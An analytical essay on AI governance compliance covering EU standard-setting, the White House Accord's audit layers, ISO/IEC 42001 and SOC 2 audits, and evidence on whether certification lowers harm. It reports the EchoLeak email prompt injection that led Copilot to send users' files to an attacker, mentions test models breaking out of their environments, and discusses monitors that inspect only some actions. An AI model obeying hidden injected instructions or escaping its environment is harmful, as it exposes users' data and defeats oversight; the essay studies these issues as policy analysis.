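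### Who sits on the European committee

JTC 21, the committee that drafts the AI Act's standards, is formally made up of countries. Each national standards body, such as DIN in Germany, runs a "mirror committee" on AI, which agrees on a national position, sends delegates and nominates experts to write the drafts. The national bodies cast the formal votes on each standard, and the votes of larger countries count for more.

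Most experts can take part only because an employer pays for their time. Some national bodies also charge for a seat. A large company can afford several seats, and if it has offices in several countries, its staff can sit on several mirror committees.

In *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that 55% of the 143 JTC 21 members it counted worked for companies or consultancies. CEN and CENELEC defend their system by saying that any interested party can join through its national body, drafts need broad agreement, and anyone can comment during the enquiry.

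This defence and the count can both be true, because a committee can be open to everyone and still fill up with people whose employers can afford to send them. But the count doesn't measure influence. It groups a self-employed consultant with an employee of a large AI developer, and it doesn't show who wrote which clause. It would be more useful to know who proposed leaving acceptable levels of risk to the provider, and who objected. Outsiders can't easily find out, because the committee's working documents are not public.

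EU law also provides for European organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests to take part in standardisation, with public funding. They can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they can't vote. On JTC 21, ANEC represents consumers and the European Trade Union Confederation represents workers, but a rejected job applicant doesn't fit clearly into either group.

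People affected by a standard may also have to pay to read it. In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that an overriding public interest justifies disclosing them. The case concerned four standards, mostly on toy safety, that two non-profits had requested from the Commission. Now that the Commission has cited EN 18286, the ruling strengthens the argument for free access to it, but not to ISO/IEC 42001, which is not a harmonised standard under the Act.

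### What vendors, consultants and auditors gain from overlap

Companies that sell compliance software have the most obvious reason to show overlap between texts. Their products let a customer collect evidence once and use it for several texts, so each additional link makes the product look more valuable. Vendors therefore have reason to advertise their most flattering coverage figure, as TheArtOfService does.

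A long list of gaps helps consultancies sell a project, but they also want the list to be short at the end to show that the project worked. Auditors can more easily sell a client a second certificate if most of the evidence for the first also counts toward the second.

The AICPA, the professional body for American accountants, and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now pair SOC 2 examinations with the newer AIUC-1 certification, according to Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*. SOC 2 is a common report on a service provider's controls. AIUC-1 adds technical tests of agents, which testers repeat every quarter. The combination could improve on a SOC 2 report alone, but the organisations that combined the two also sell or promote both.

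A vendor's interest in the result doesn't make its mapping wrong. TheArtOfService also published its much lower figure. But a buyer should treat a commercial mapping without written reasons as an advertisement. If the vendor gives reasons, the buyer can ask someone who earns nothing from the sale to check twenty or thirty of the links.

### Mappings made by machines

Comparing two texts by hand is slow, so software increasingly suggests the links between them. One method converts each requirement into a list of numbers and measures how close two lists are. This helps find candidate links, but the score is the same in both directions, so it can't show which requirement is a subset of the other. The method can also miss contradictions, since a rule to delete logs and a rule to keep them would probably score as very similar.

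A language model can also choose a label for each link, such as "subset of", and give a reason. TheArtOfService uses a model to generate arguments against each proposed link, which probably removes many weak ones. But this step doesn't measure how many of the remaining links an expert would accept, or how many good links the software missed.

Hardly any published studies measure how well AI models map AI governance texts. The closest evidence is a 2025 test by Kholkar and Ahuja, in which even the best model missed many of the rules that engineers had found in design documents. Mapping two standards to each other is a different task, and current models may do it better than a hurried consultant would, but a customer can't tell without a test.

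A good test would need reference answers from several experts who worked separately, and a careful measure of how far they agreed. Suppose two experts compare the AI RMF's 72 outcomes with the 38 controls in ISO/IEC 42001, a total of 2,736 pairs. Each expert links 100 pairs, and 50 of these are the same. They agree on 96% of all pairs because both left most pairs unlinked, but they agree on only a third of the 150 pairs that at least one of them linked.

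Cohen's kappa, a standard measure, corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (*pₒ* − *pₑ*) / (1 − *pₑ*),

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. Here *pₒ* is 0.963 and *pₑ* is 0.930, so κ is about 0.48, which most researchers would call moderate. A vendor could truthfully advertise that its model agrees with an expert 96% of the time and still have a mapping that shares only half its links with the expert's.

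### The White House Accord

Six AI companies are now turning a short political text into controls, with a deadline of the end of January 2027. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI). Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it is two pages long, including a page for signatures. Trump called it "morally binding", but it creates no legal duties, and Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody announced a way to enforce it.

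The accord contains four "layers", which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) quotes at length. The accord gave no dates, but Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the companies agreed on some at a meeting with the administration's AI task force on 3 December.

| Layer | What the companies agreed to in September | What they added in December |
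|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that models don't hack other systems | A roadmap by 31 December and minimum internal standards by 31 January |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that someone fixes any problems | Form the team by 31 December |
| External auditor or evaluator | Obtain independent assessments of whether the controls are "operating as intended" | Hire an auditor by 31 December, with no date for finishing the work |
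| Board committee | Oversee the work and receive the reports | "Aim" to hold a meeting by 31 January |

The signatories will write the minimum standards themselves. In September they agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices. In December they "committed to having in place minimum internal standards for internal controls", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The word "internal" could mean one shared text or six separate ones. *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the task force will communicate with the companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. If so, the forum would be a natural place to draft a shared text, though no official has said that it will do so.

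The government has a smaller role. Two officials, Jay Clayton and Sean Cairncross, run a working group on the accord (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The task force also asked the President's science advisers for a report on AI risks, including "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The working group may well comment on the companies' drafts, but the administration has announced no procedure for approving or rejecting them. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so its time runs out on 12 February, almost two weeks after the companies' standards should be in place.

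The administration had considered a more formal arrangement, and in the summer it circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory organisation for leading AI developers. The plan stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. FINRA, a similar body in finance, writes rules for American brokers, which a government agency approves, and can fine the brokers. The accord has no such body, and each company mainly has to police itself, although Trump told reporters that the companies are "going to be policing each other", according to Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*.

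The September text requires companies to ensure that models do not access technical systems in "unintended" ways, but the December statement uses "unexpected" instead. A company that has seen its test models break out of their environments several times might expect the next one to try, even though it doesn't intend this. The change may be careless drafting, but an engineer working from the December version could build the wrong monitor.

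### Who chooses the auditor

Each company hires its own auditor. It must do so a month before the minimum standards are due, so it may choose the auditor before either of them knows what the auditor will check.

The phrase "operating as intended" also means that the company sets the standard it is audited against. A company might intend its monitor to examine one in every 100 actions that a model takes. An auditor who confirmed that it does so would have to report that the control works as intended, even if the model broke into another company's server during one of the 99 unexamined actions. The December statement instead describes the auditor's job as monitoring "model safety", which could include checking whether the monitor examines enough actions. The companies haven't said which description they will follow.

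Desai, who runs the audit firm Schellman, objects that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to assess a company, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could keep its promise by hiring a demanding evaluator, and another by hiring the firm that had designed its controls, giving it a narrow task and publishing a favourable report. She wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and independent review of the auditors' work.

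Desai's article discloses that her firm, Schellman, sells accredited AI assurance, so the firm would gain from rules that favour accredited auditors. Such rules could exclude small research groups that know much more about how models misbehave. Desai partly allows for this by saying that neither technical evaluators nor assurance professionals are automatically qualified to assess everything. *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commentary by another technology auditor, openly discusses the commercial side and argues that a credible market would also protect careful auditors from being undercut by careless ones. Within six weeks of the accord, EY, which sells both audits and consulting, was offering boards advice on it in *What boards need to know about the White House Accord* (Smith, Link and colleagues, 2026).

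Desai's main point holds whatever her motives, because anyone can check it against the accord. Her interest matters more for the remedy, because people who don't sell audits should decide what qualifies someone to do them. Existing arrangements for outside access raise similar doubts, and Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, questions whether Anthropic's approach to independent evaluations will lead to meaningful oversight.

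### Do regulated firms define compliance?

The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how American employers responded to civil rights law. In *Working Law* (2016), she argued that the law's meaning had come partly from the employers it was supposed to control, a process she called legal endogeneity. It goes roughly as follows:

1. Lawmakers ban discrimination without specifying what an employer must do.
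2. Employers create visible structures, such as written policies, diversity officers and complaints procedures.
3. Lawyers, consultants and personnel managers spread these structures as good practice, and adapt them to the aims of management.
4. Judges see the structures everywhere and begin to treat them as signs of compliance, without asking whether they work.

Edelman and four colleagues tested the last step in *When Organizations Rule* (2011), using a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly deferred to employers' structures. Deference was most likely when the person suing had little power and when the case depended on things a judge couldn't observe directly. The study doesn't show that every structure was useless, and a judge who defers to a working complaints procedure may reach the right result.

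The legal scholar Ari Waldman found a similar pattern in data protection. In *Privacy Law's False Promise* (2019), he argued that companies meet their duties with assessments, policies and paper trails that may do little for the people whose data they hold. He also noted that vendors of privacy software build their own reading of the law into their products. Customers adopt that reading, often without noticing. The same could easily happen with a vendor's table of links between ISO/IEC 42001 and the AI Act.

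European standards speed up the process Edelman described. American judges took decades to start deferring to employers' compliance structures, while the AI Act requires authorities from the outset to presume that a provider complies if it follows a cited standard. The Commission's check before it cites a standard is therefore much more important than it looks. The White House Accord could follow Edelman's process more closely, because its signatories accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. If Congress does so in a few years, six companies will already be using standards they wrote, and auditors will have been trained to check them.

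The usual argument for letting practitioners write the mappings is that only they know what can be built. Trump made a version of it when he said, in remarks quoted by Duball, that it is very hard for outsiders to "get into these models". The argument has some merit, because someone who has never run an agent may not realise that a stop button can leave a payment half finished, and may write a rule that makes things worse. Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan make a fuller case in *Privacy on the Ground* (2015). They interviewed corporate privacy officers in several countries and found that vague law could lead to serious protection when it gave capable professionals inside companies the authority to interpret it. They also found that those professionals drew much of their influence from active regulators and the fear of bad publicity.

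That last finding makes the reply a weaker defence of the accord. Few outsiders could punish the signatories for breaking their promise, although regulators can investigate them under existing law and people can sue over harm. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, also quoted by Duball, argues that only liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers will reduce the risks. Dario Amodei, who signed for Anthropic, called the accord only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

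Engineers' practical knowledge also covers only part of what the drafters have to decide. They know how quickly a monitor can stop an agent and how many false alarms it will raise. But they have no special knowledge of how many break-ins the public should tolerate in exchange for faster testing, and strict limits would burden their employer. The six companies could draft the technical parts of their minimum standards and publish them with reasons before they take effect. Somebody else could set the limits and appoint the auditors.

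## What audits establish, and what compliance achieved in information security

Even an auditor with no ties to a company can only report on what the audit examined. For the rule that a manager must approve the purchasing agent's orders above €5,000, an auditor could reach three quite different findings:

- **Design:** The rule would hold every large order if the software and the managers followed the written procedure. The auditor can establish this by reading the procedure and the policy code.
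- **Operation:** The rule worked from January to June. The auditor takes a sample of large orders from those months and finds a prior approval for each.
- **Effect:** The company lost less money to mistaken orders than it would have lost without the rule. Someone has to estimate what would have happened otherwise, and the company's own records can't show that.

A control can pass the first two tests and still do little good, as Anthropic's experiment with approval prompts showed.

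In a SOC 2 Type 1 report, an accountant gives an opinion on whether a service provider's controls were suitably designed on a given date. A Type 2 report also covers whether they operated effectively over a period, usually three to twelve months. The provider chooses its own controls, and the accountant judges whether they meet the criteria. The criteria always include security, and the provider can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy.

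A Type 2 report describes the auditor's tests and their results, so a customer can see, for example, that two of 25 former employees in the sample still had working passwords. Customers also need to check what the report leaves out. A provider may exclude its own suppliers, such as the company whose language model runs the agent, and may assume that customers run certain controls themselves.

An ISO/IEC 42001 audit has two stages, under rules reproduced in the *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a checklist from NABCB, the Indian board that accredits certification bodies. In stage 1, auditors study the design of the management system and decide whether the company is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they check whether the company has implemented the system and follows its own policies, objectives and procedures.

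| | Design | Operation | Effect on harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 Type 1 | Yes, on one date | No | No |
| SOC 2 Type 2 | Yes | Yes, over a stated period | No |
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | Yes, for the management system | Partly, through stage 2 and yearly follow-up audits | Only as far as the company's own objectives cover it |

The last entry needs explaining because the rules tell auditors to determine the "effectiveness" of the management system and whether it has achieved its objectives. The company sets those objectives. If one is to train all recruiters who use the screening agent, the auditor can confirm that the company achieved it without learning anything about rejected applicants. If the company instead set a maximum rate of wrongful rejections, the audit would come much closer to a finding about harm, but it would still lack a comparison with what would have happened without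 the management system.

### What a certificate covers

The company applies for a certificate with a particular scope, so it could seek one for its purchasing agent and leave out the riskier screening agent. The certification body must ensure that the scope includes all significant processes and risks relevant to the AI system, and the company may not imply that the certificate covers anything else. A customer who sees only "ISO/IEC 42001 certified" on a website still has to ask which system the certificate covers.

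Within the certified scope, the statement of applicability lists the controls the company applies and gives reasons for including or excluding particular controls. The certificate identifies the version of the statement it is based on. Two companies can therefore be certified to the same standard with different controls, and an outsider needs both statements to compare the certificates.

Auditors then examine a sample of the evidence. Suppose the purchasing agent placed 500 large orders in a year, ten of them without approval. An auditor who picked 25 orders at random would miss all ten about 60% of the time. The rules require auditors to tell the company that sampling adds uncertainty and to include a disclaimer about sampling in the audit report. A customer who receives only the certificate doesn't see this disclaimer.

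Certificates normally run for three years, with a follow-up audit at least once a calendar year. Before it gets the certificate, a company must correct any major failure to meet the standard, but it needs only an acceptable plan for correcting minor ones. The certificate must state that it doesn't authorise the company to label products, processes or services. To put a mark of conformity on the agent itself, the company needs a separate product certification scheme, according to the introduction to ISO/IEC 42006, the standard for bodies that certify AI management systems (ISO/IEC, 2025). A note in the general rules for certification bodies also describes the audit as "not a legal compliance audit".

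### Who may carry out the audit

ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds AI-specific conditions to those general rules. Auditors need at least four years of practical experience in information technology or data protection, and at least one year with AI systems. They also need 24 hours of relevant training and recent experience auditing management systems. The team leader should have trained on at least three ISO/IEC 42001 audits, but for a transition period of about two years, three information security audits are accepted instead.

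The audit team must collectively know the risks of AI, the law that applies to it and the technology in scope. It must also be able to trace signs of an incident that seriously harmed people back to the part of the management system that failed. This requirement is useful because it ties the paperwork to events outside the company. But the conditions don't require anyone to attack the agent. Auditors gather evidence through interviews, observation and documents, and may use other methods. A company can withhold source code and raw data as confidential unless the certification body decides it can't do an adequate audit without them.

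The length of the audit depends largely on staff numbers. NSAI, Ireland's standards body, starts from the number of people involved in the AI life cycle and then adjusts for the characteristics of the organisation and its AI. The adjustment matters a great deal for agents because three engineers can run a thousand of them.

To limit conflicts of interest, a certification body may not advise its ISO/IEC 42001 clients on AI management, information security, data protection or risk management, and may not carry out their internal audits. Someone other than the auditors must make the final decision on the certificate. These rules are stricter than anything in the White House Accord. However, the client chooses and pays the certification body, so a strict body risks losing business.

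Industrial plants in the Indian state of Gujarat had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Esther Duflo and colleagues randomly placed some plants under a different system, which assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading was within the legal limit, and the plants they audited reduced their pollution. The study concerns chimneys and waste water, where a second person can repeat a measurement, but it is one of the few experiments that test whether a change in auditing reduced harm.

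### Microsoft 365 Copilot and EchoLeak

In 2025, researchers disclosed a critical flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an ISO/IEC 42001-certified assistant that can read a user's email, documents and chats. Mastermind, an accredited certification body, issued the certificate, as Bell (2025) announced in *Microsoft 365 Copilot Achieves ISO/IEC 42001:2023 Certification*. The certificate covers Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft's *ISO/IEC 42001:2023 overview*. A customer that wants a certificate for its own use of Copilot has to hire an assessor to examine its own controls.

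The flaw, which its discoverers called EchoLeak, allowed prompt injection by email. Hidden instructions in an ordinary-looking message to an employee could make Copilot collect confidential information from that employee's files and send it to the attacker. The employee didn't have to click on anything. The flaw received a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, according to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*.

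| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2025 | The security company Aim Security finds the flaw and contacts Microsoft |
| 25 March 2025 | Microsoft announces Copilot's certificate |
| April 2025 | Microsoft attempts a fix |
| May 2025 | Microsoft discovers further problems related to the flaw |
| 11 June 2025 | Aim Security publishes its findings after Microsoft has fixed the flaw |
| July 2025 | ISO and IEC publish ISO/IEC 42006 |

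When Microsoft announced the certificate, part of the company already knew that the product had a critical flaw. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) gives the dates for the flaw. A certificate can therefore be valid while the product it covers is open to a serious attack, and a buyer shouldn't treat it as the result of a security test.

The case doesn't show that Mastermind did a bad audit. Its task was to assess how Microsoft manages AI, and a company with a good management system can still have flawed products, as long as it finds and fixes the flaws. By that standard, Microsoft's handling of the report is better evidence about the system than the flaw is, and that evidence is mixed. Microsoft investigated and said that no customers had been affected, but the repair took five months, which Aim's co-founder called "on the (very) high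 side".

One case also cannot show whether certification makes flaws less likely. Aim's researchers spent about three months examining Copilot because so many companies use it, and a less popular assistant without a certificate might have had worse flaws that nobody looked for. Aim also sells protection for AI systems, so it had a reason to describe the problem dramatically.

Help Net Security's *Microsoft's Copilot trust test* reports that Copilot's 2026 audit, like the previous one, recorded no failures to meet the standard and no suggestions for improvement. This is compatible with the EchoLeak vulnerability, because auditors record failures to meet specific requirements of the standard, and a product can have a vulnerability without failing any of them.

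In March 2026, malware infected LiteLLM, open-source software for working with language models, through a compromised dependency. Apostol reports in *Delve Provided Certifications for LiteLLM Before Malware Breach* that the malware stole login details. LiteLLM's website advertised credentials for SOC 2 and ISO 27001, the main international standard for managing information security. Delve, the start-up that had reportedly handled the certification work, was already facing accusations about fake SOC 2 reports. According to TechInformed, Delve denied the accusations and said that only independent auditors issue the reports. LiteLLM then announced that it would get certified again. Its customers couldn't have judged the quality of the earlier audits from the names of the standards on its website. The breach doesn't establish that those audits were poor, since malware in someone else's code can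 also reach a well-run company.

### What perfect compliance leaves open

Organisations have been complying with information security rules for much longer than with AI rules, so researchers have been able to ask whether the security rules are adequate and whether organisations that follow them suffer less harm.

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong if an organisation complied perfectly with a standard. Six researchers went line by line through three American texts: the tax authority's rules for protecting tax data, the payment card industry's standard, and a standard for the electricity grid. They found 148 security issues, including requirements that nobody could enforce as written, processes with missing steps, ambiguous specifications, and rules that left data exposed.

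Experts who worked with the standards then assessed 49 of the 148 issues. They confirmed that 36 were present in their own organisations, judged that another ten could plausibly occur elsewhere, and rejected three. The 94% that they confirmed or found plausible can't be extended to all 148 issues, because the experts were few and didn't assess the other 99. The study also counted possible problems and didn't count breaches.

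The experts confirmed that organisations commonly use the standards as literal checklists, which is when the gaps do the most damage. Stevens and colleagues also found no clear way to report a fault in a standard. Someone who finds a dangerous clause may not know whom to tell, whereas a researcher who finds a bug in a product can usually contact the vendor, as Aim did with Microsoft.

Many organisations know that the standards are incomplete. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu et al., 2022) examines how providers of essential services add their own security measures to fill gaps in the mandatory programmes. This is good practice, but it makes the effect of compliance harder to measure. If a compliant hospital with extra safeguards suffers few breaches, the extra safeguards may be the reason.

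### Why certified firms would look safer anyway

The best-known figure on outcomes comes from Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme with five technical controls: firewalls, secure configuration, prompt updates, restricted user access and protection against malware. For the basic certificate, an assessor reviews the company's answers to a questionnaire. Cyber Essentials Plus adds hands-on tests. In October 2025, British ministers told the heads of leading companies in a letter that organisations with Cyber Essentials are 92% less likely to make a claim on their cyber insurance than those without it.

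This large difference doesn't show that the certificate prevented 92% of claims, because companies choose whether to apply, and those that take security seriously may be more likely to do so. That could make certificates look effective even if they had no effect. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 500 careful firms and 500 careless ones, and that 4% of the careful firms and 12% of the careless ones suffer a breach each year, whether or not they are certified. Of these firms, 400 careful ones and 100 careless ones get certified.

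| | Certified | Not certified |
|---|---|---|
| Careful firms | 16 breaches in 400 firms (4%) | 4 breaches in 100 firms (4%) |
| Careless firms | 12 breaches in 100 firms (12%) | 48 breaches in 400 firms (12%) |
| All firms | 28 breaches in 500 firms (5.6%) | 52 breaches in 500 firms (10.4%) |

Certified firms suffer 46% fewer breaches, although the certificate itself does not reduce breaches. Among careful firms, and likewise among careless ones, breach rates are the same with or without a certificate. In practice, researchers cannot make this comparison, because they can see a firm's size and sector but not how much its managers care about security.

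But selection could produce a difference of at most 67% in this example, even if every careful firm and no careless firm got certified, because careless firms are only three times as likely to suffer a breach. To produce 92%, they would have to be at least 12.5 times as likely. That is a big gap for carefulness alone to explain, but other differences could add to it. Certified firms might be smaller, work in sectors that attract fewer criminals and be less inclined to claim for minor losses. If certified firms had three such advantages, and each made uncertified firms 2.3 times as likely to claim by comparison, uncertified firms would be about 12 times as likely to claim overall. The 92% figure was published without the breakdown needed to rule this out.

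Other evidence also suggests that the five controls do some good. In *Basic Cyber Hygiene* (2019), Jose Such and colleagues examined a sample of 200 known vulnerabilities that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. They found that the controls would fully or partly mitigate almost all of them in small firms' networks. This shows how well the controls work when they are set up properly, which companies that fill in a questionnaire may not have done.

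St. James's Place, a British wealth manager, required its roughly 2,800 partner firms to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus and reported a fall of about 80% in security incidents. Self-selection is less of a concern here because careless firms couldn't opt out. However, the attacks on these firms may have changed over the same period, and if the company introduced the requirement after an unusually bad year, some of the fall would probably have happened anyway.

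### Hospitals before and after

A study can deal with both problems by following certified and uncertified organisations over time. Suppose breaches per 100 hospitals fall from ten to six after certification, while at similar hospitals without it they fall from ten to eight. The decline of two at the uncertified hospitals presumably had other causes, so this method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts it from the decline of four and attributes the remaining two to certification. This removes the effect of any stable difference between the groups, such as a history of careful management, but the estimate is still wrong if hospitals get certified just as they are improving for another reason.

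*Meaningful Healthcare Security* (2018), by Juhee Kwon and Eric Johnson, combined this approach with matching on observable characteristics. An American programme paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records if they attested to meeting certain standards, including an analysis of security risks. Hospitals that attested had fewer breaches by outsiders in the short term, but no further improvement the next year. Accidental breaches by staff first rose and later fell. Attestation was not linked to malicious breaches by staff.

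The early rise in accidents might mean that staff struggled with new systems or that hospitals became better at noticing mistakes, and we can't tell which from a count of reported breaches. An effective audit might make an organisation look worse at first, which is a problem for anyone who judges certificates by reported incidents.

*When Do IT Security Investments Matter?* (2017), by Corey Angst and colleagues, covers more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 breaches between 2005 and 2013. Having more security technology was not in itself associated with fewer breaches. The technology was less effective in hospitals that adopted it symbolically, to look legitimate, than in those that built security into their work. But the researchers inferred symbolic adoption from characteristics such as a hospital's size, age and ownership, and didn't observe whether anyone used the tools properly.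 Other weaknesses of hospitals with those characteristics could therefore explain part of the result.

Random assignment is the best way to deal with selection effects, and researchers have used it to test security training, a very common compliance measure. For *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Grant Ho, Ariana Mirian and colleagues sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned employees who fell for a message to different kinds of training or to none. The failure rate on later tests was less than two percentage points lower among trained employees. The study also found no significant relationship between having recently completed the annual awareness course and failing a simulated attack, although employees weren't randomly assigned to that course.

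An auditor could examine the annual course, confirm that every employee had completed it, and truthfully report that the control was well designed and operating, even if the course had barely reduced the organisation's risk.

### Which controls seem to work

Insurers have a financial reason to learn which controls prevent claims, and they have data on thousands of firms. In *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments* (2023), the insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared clients' answers to security questionnaires with their later claims. Firms that reported hardening their systems, for example by removing unnecessary features and default passwords, were more than five times less likely to have an incident. Firms that reported using multi-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password to log in, were just 1.4 times less likely to have one, and only if they used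 it for all remote access, administrator accounts and sensitive data.

The insurer At-Bay (2025) reported that customers with certain remote-access products from Cisco and Citrix were nearly seven times as likely to be attacked as those where it detected no such product. External scans are better evidence than questionnaires because firms can't exaggerate their answers. But firms that run their own remote-access equipment may also be larger or have older systems, so replacing the product might not reduce their risk sevenfold. Insurers and brokers also often sell security services that these figures help to promote.

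Daniel Woods and Sezaneh Seymour (2024) reviewed insurers' reports and academic studies in *Evidence-based Cybersecurity Policy?*. The two measures that most consistently ranked as most effective were reducing the number of systems exposed to the internet and installing updates quickly. Multi-factor authentication protected individual accounts well, but it protected organisations less well when they used it inconsistently. Woods and Seymour conclude that how an organisation implements a control matters more than whether it has the control. Most of the underlying studies are observational, so the ranking may partly reflect other differences between firms that manage to update quickly and those that don't.

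This conclusion weakens the case for coverage percentages, which count a control as present or absent. Woods and Seymour also argue that laws requiring specific controls are unlikely to reduce risk. That seems right for a law that only requires a firm to "have" a process for updates, but less so for a rule with a testable standard. Cyber Essentials, for instance, requires firms to install critical updates within 14 days. An assessor can check that requirement, and it covers the part of the control that appears to matter.

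### From networks to agents

Some of this experience applies directly to AI agents, which run on servers that need updates and use accounts that attackers can steal. Restricting Copilot's access to files would have limited what an EchoLeak attacker could take, even with the flaw still there. The lesson about partial implementation also applies. A company that checks nine of its agent's ten tools at runtime may gain much less than 90% of the protection, because an attacker can use the tenth.

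Audit periods fit agents less well because the underlying model can change between audits. Neowin's *Microsoft 365 Copilot clears AI security audit once again* reports that Copilot went from using only OpenAI's models to using Anthropic's as well between the 2025 and 2026 audits. Under the general rules, a certified company must promptly inform its certification body of changes that may affect its management system, such as major changes to processes or key managers. A new model can alter how an agent responds to a hidden instruction without such a change. Similarly, a SOC 2 report that a customer reads in November may describe how the controls worked from January to June, around a model that the provider has since replaced.

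Auditors also often assume that an automated control behaves the same way on every run, so they test it only once. That is reasonable for the €5,000 rule in policy code, but not for a guardrail that relies on a language model's judgement, which can vary between runs. Suppose such a guardrail lets through one harmful action in 100. It would pass a single test 99% of the time, and 25 tests in a row 78% of the time. An auditor would need 299 tests for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. An agent that attempted 10,000 harmful actions would get about 100 past the guardrail. Attackers make this worse, because they keep trying inputs until one works rather than picking them at random.

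Shared models also make it harder to study outcomes. Breaches at two hospitals are often separate events, so a study of 5,000 hospitals contains a lot of information. EchoLeak, by contrast, was a single flaw in a service that many companies used, and Microsoft had to fix it for all of them. If a thousand companies run agents on the same model and none has an incident this year, that may be closer to one observation than to a thousand. A comparison of certified with uncertified companies could therefore miss the main source of risk.

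## Whether compliance lowers the risk of deployed AI agents

Researchers who studied whether security standards made hospitals safer had years of breach records to work with. Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of whether AI agents under a compliance framework cause less harm than the same agents would have caused without it.

### What a test would have to measure

Suppose the company with the purchasing agent adopts ISO/IEC 42001 in January and loses €40,000 to mistaken orders over the following year. To judge whether the standard helped, someone would need to know how many orders the agent placed, which controls were running and when they started, and roughly how much the company would have lost without the standard.

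Even counting the harm is difficult. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) compares definitions of an AI incident and finds that they differ on near misses. If a bank clerk stops an agent's €60,000 payment to a fraudster, the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures, would count the event, but it wouldn't be a serious incident under the AI Act, whose definition requires actual harm. It is also unclear whether a fault that recurs in a thousand deployments of one model counts as one incident or a thousand.

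Measuring risk from incident counts also requires knowing how much agents are used. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild lists 3,607 public user complaints about misbehaving agents and rates 121 of them as severe. A language model sorted the complaints, nobody has verified them, and nobody knows how many sessions went well. If the number of complaints doubles next year, agents may have become worse, or twice as many people may be using them.

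Evidence that a single control works does not show how much a compliance framework lowers risk, because some companies would install the control anyway. Imagine 100 companies whose agents each take ten harmful actions a year without a certain guardrail and five with it. Sixty of the companies would install the guardrail without the framework, and the framework persuades ten more. The total falls from 700 harmful actions to 650, or about 7%, although the guardrail halves the number at each company that installs it. The framework could do more than this if, for example, it leads someone to notice a problem that no guardrail covers, or less if staff neglect other safeguards while they prepare for the audit.

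### The study of 480 incidents

*Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* (Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz, 2026) contains the closest thing to outcome data. It narrows 1,365 records from the AI Incident Database to 480 incidents by keeping those from 2020 to 2026 that concerned the governance of AI in use, then removing malicious misuse, misinformation, scams and copyright disputes.

For each incident, software searched the reports and other recorded details for signs that an organisation had taken the post-deployment measures set out in the AI Act, the AI RMF and the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. For instance, words about recalls or shutdowns counted as evidence that the organisation had met the AI RMF's outcomes on withdrawing a system.

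In 77.1% of incidents, the software found no evidence of the post-market monitoring that Article 72 of the AI Act requires of providers of high-risk systems. It found evidence of a data protection impact assessment in only 0.4%. But once the harm was known, organisations responded to 57.5% of incidents with some kind of recall, suspension or removal.

Organisations detected 24 of the incidents through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators or courts revealed the other 456. The study rated 87.5% of the self-detected incidents as fully or partly compliant with Article 72, compared with 5.3% of those revealed by outsiders.

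Much of this contrast comes from the method. The software judged compliance with Article 72 partly by how the incident was detected, so an incident that a company's own monitoring caught already had one sign of compliance. The paper's statistical test rules out only chance, which was never the likely explanation. The gap is much smaller for the AI RMF (95.8% against 58.1%), where the rating draws on more kinds of evidence.

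The word "non-compliant" is also misleading. The AI Act's high-risk duties had not begun when these incidents happened, and the earliest incidents predate the Commission's proposal for the Act. The two groups together include all 480 incidents, so the study seems to have applied Article 72 to every system, whether or not the law would class it as high-risk. A company may also monitor a system closely without journalists reporting it. Mumtaz and colleagues recognise that missing evidence doesn't prove a breach, and they propose checking how the software coded the incidents against expert judgement in future work.

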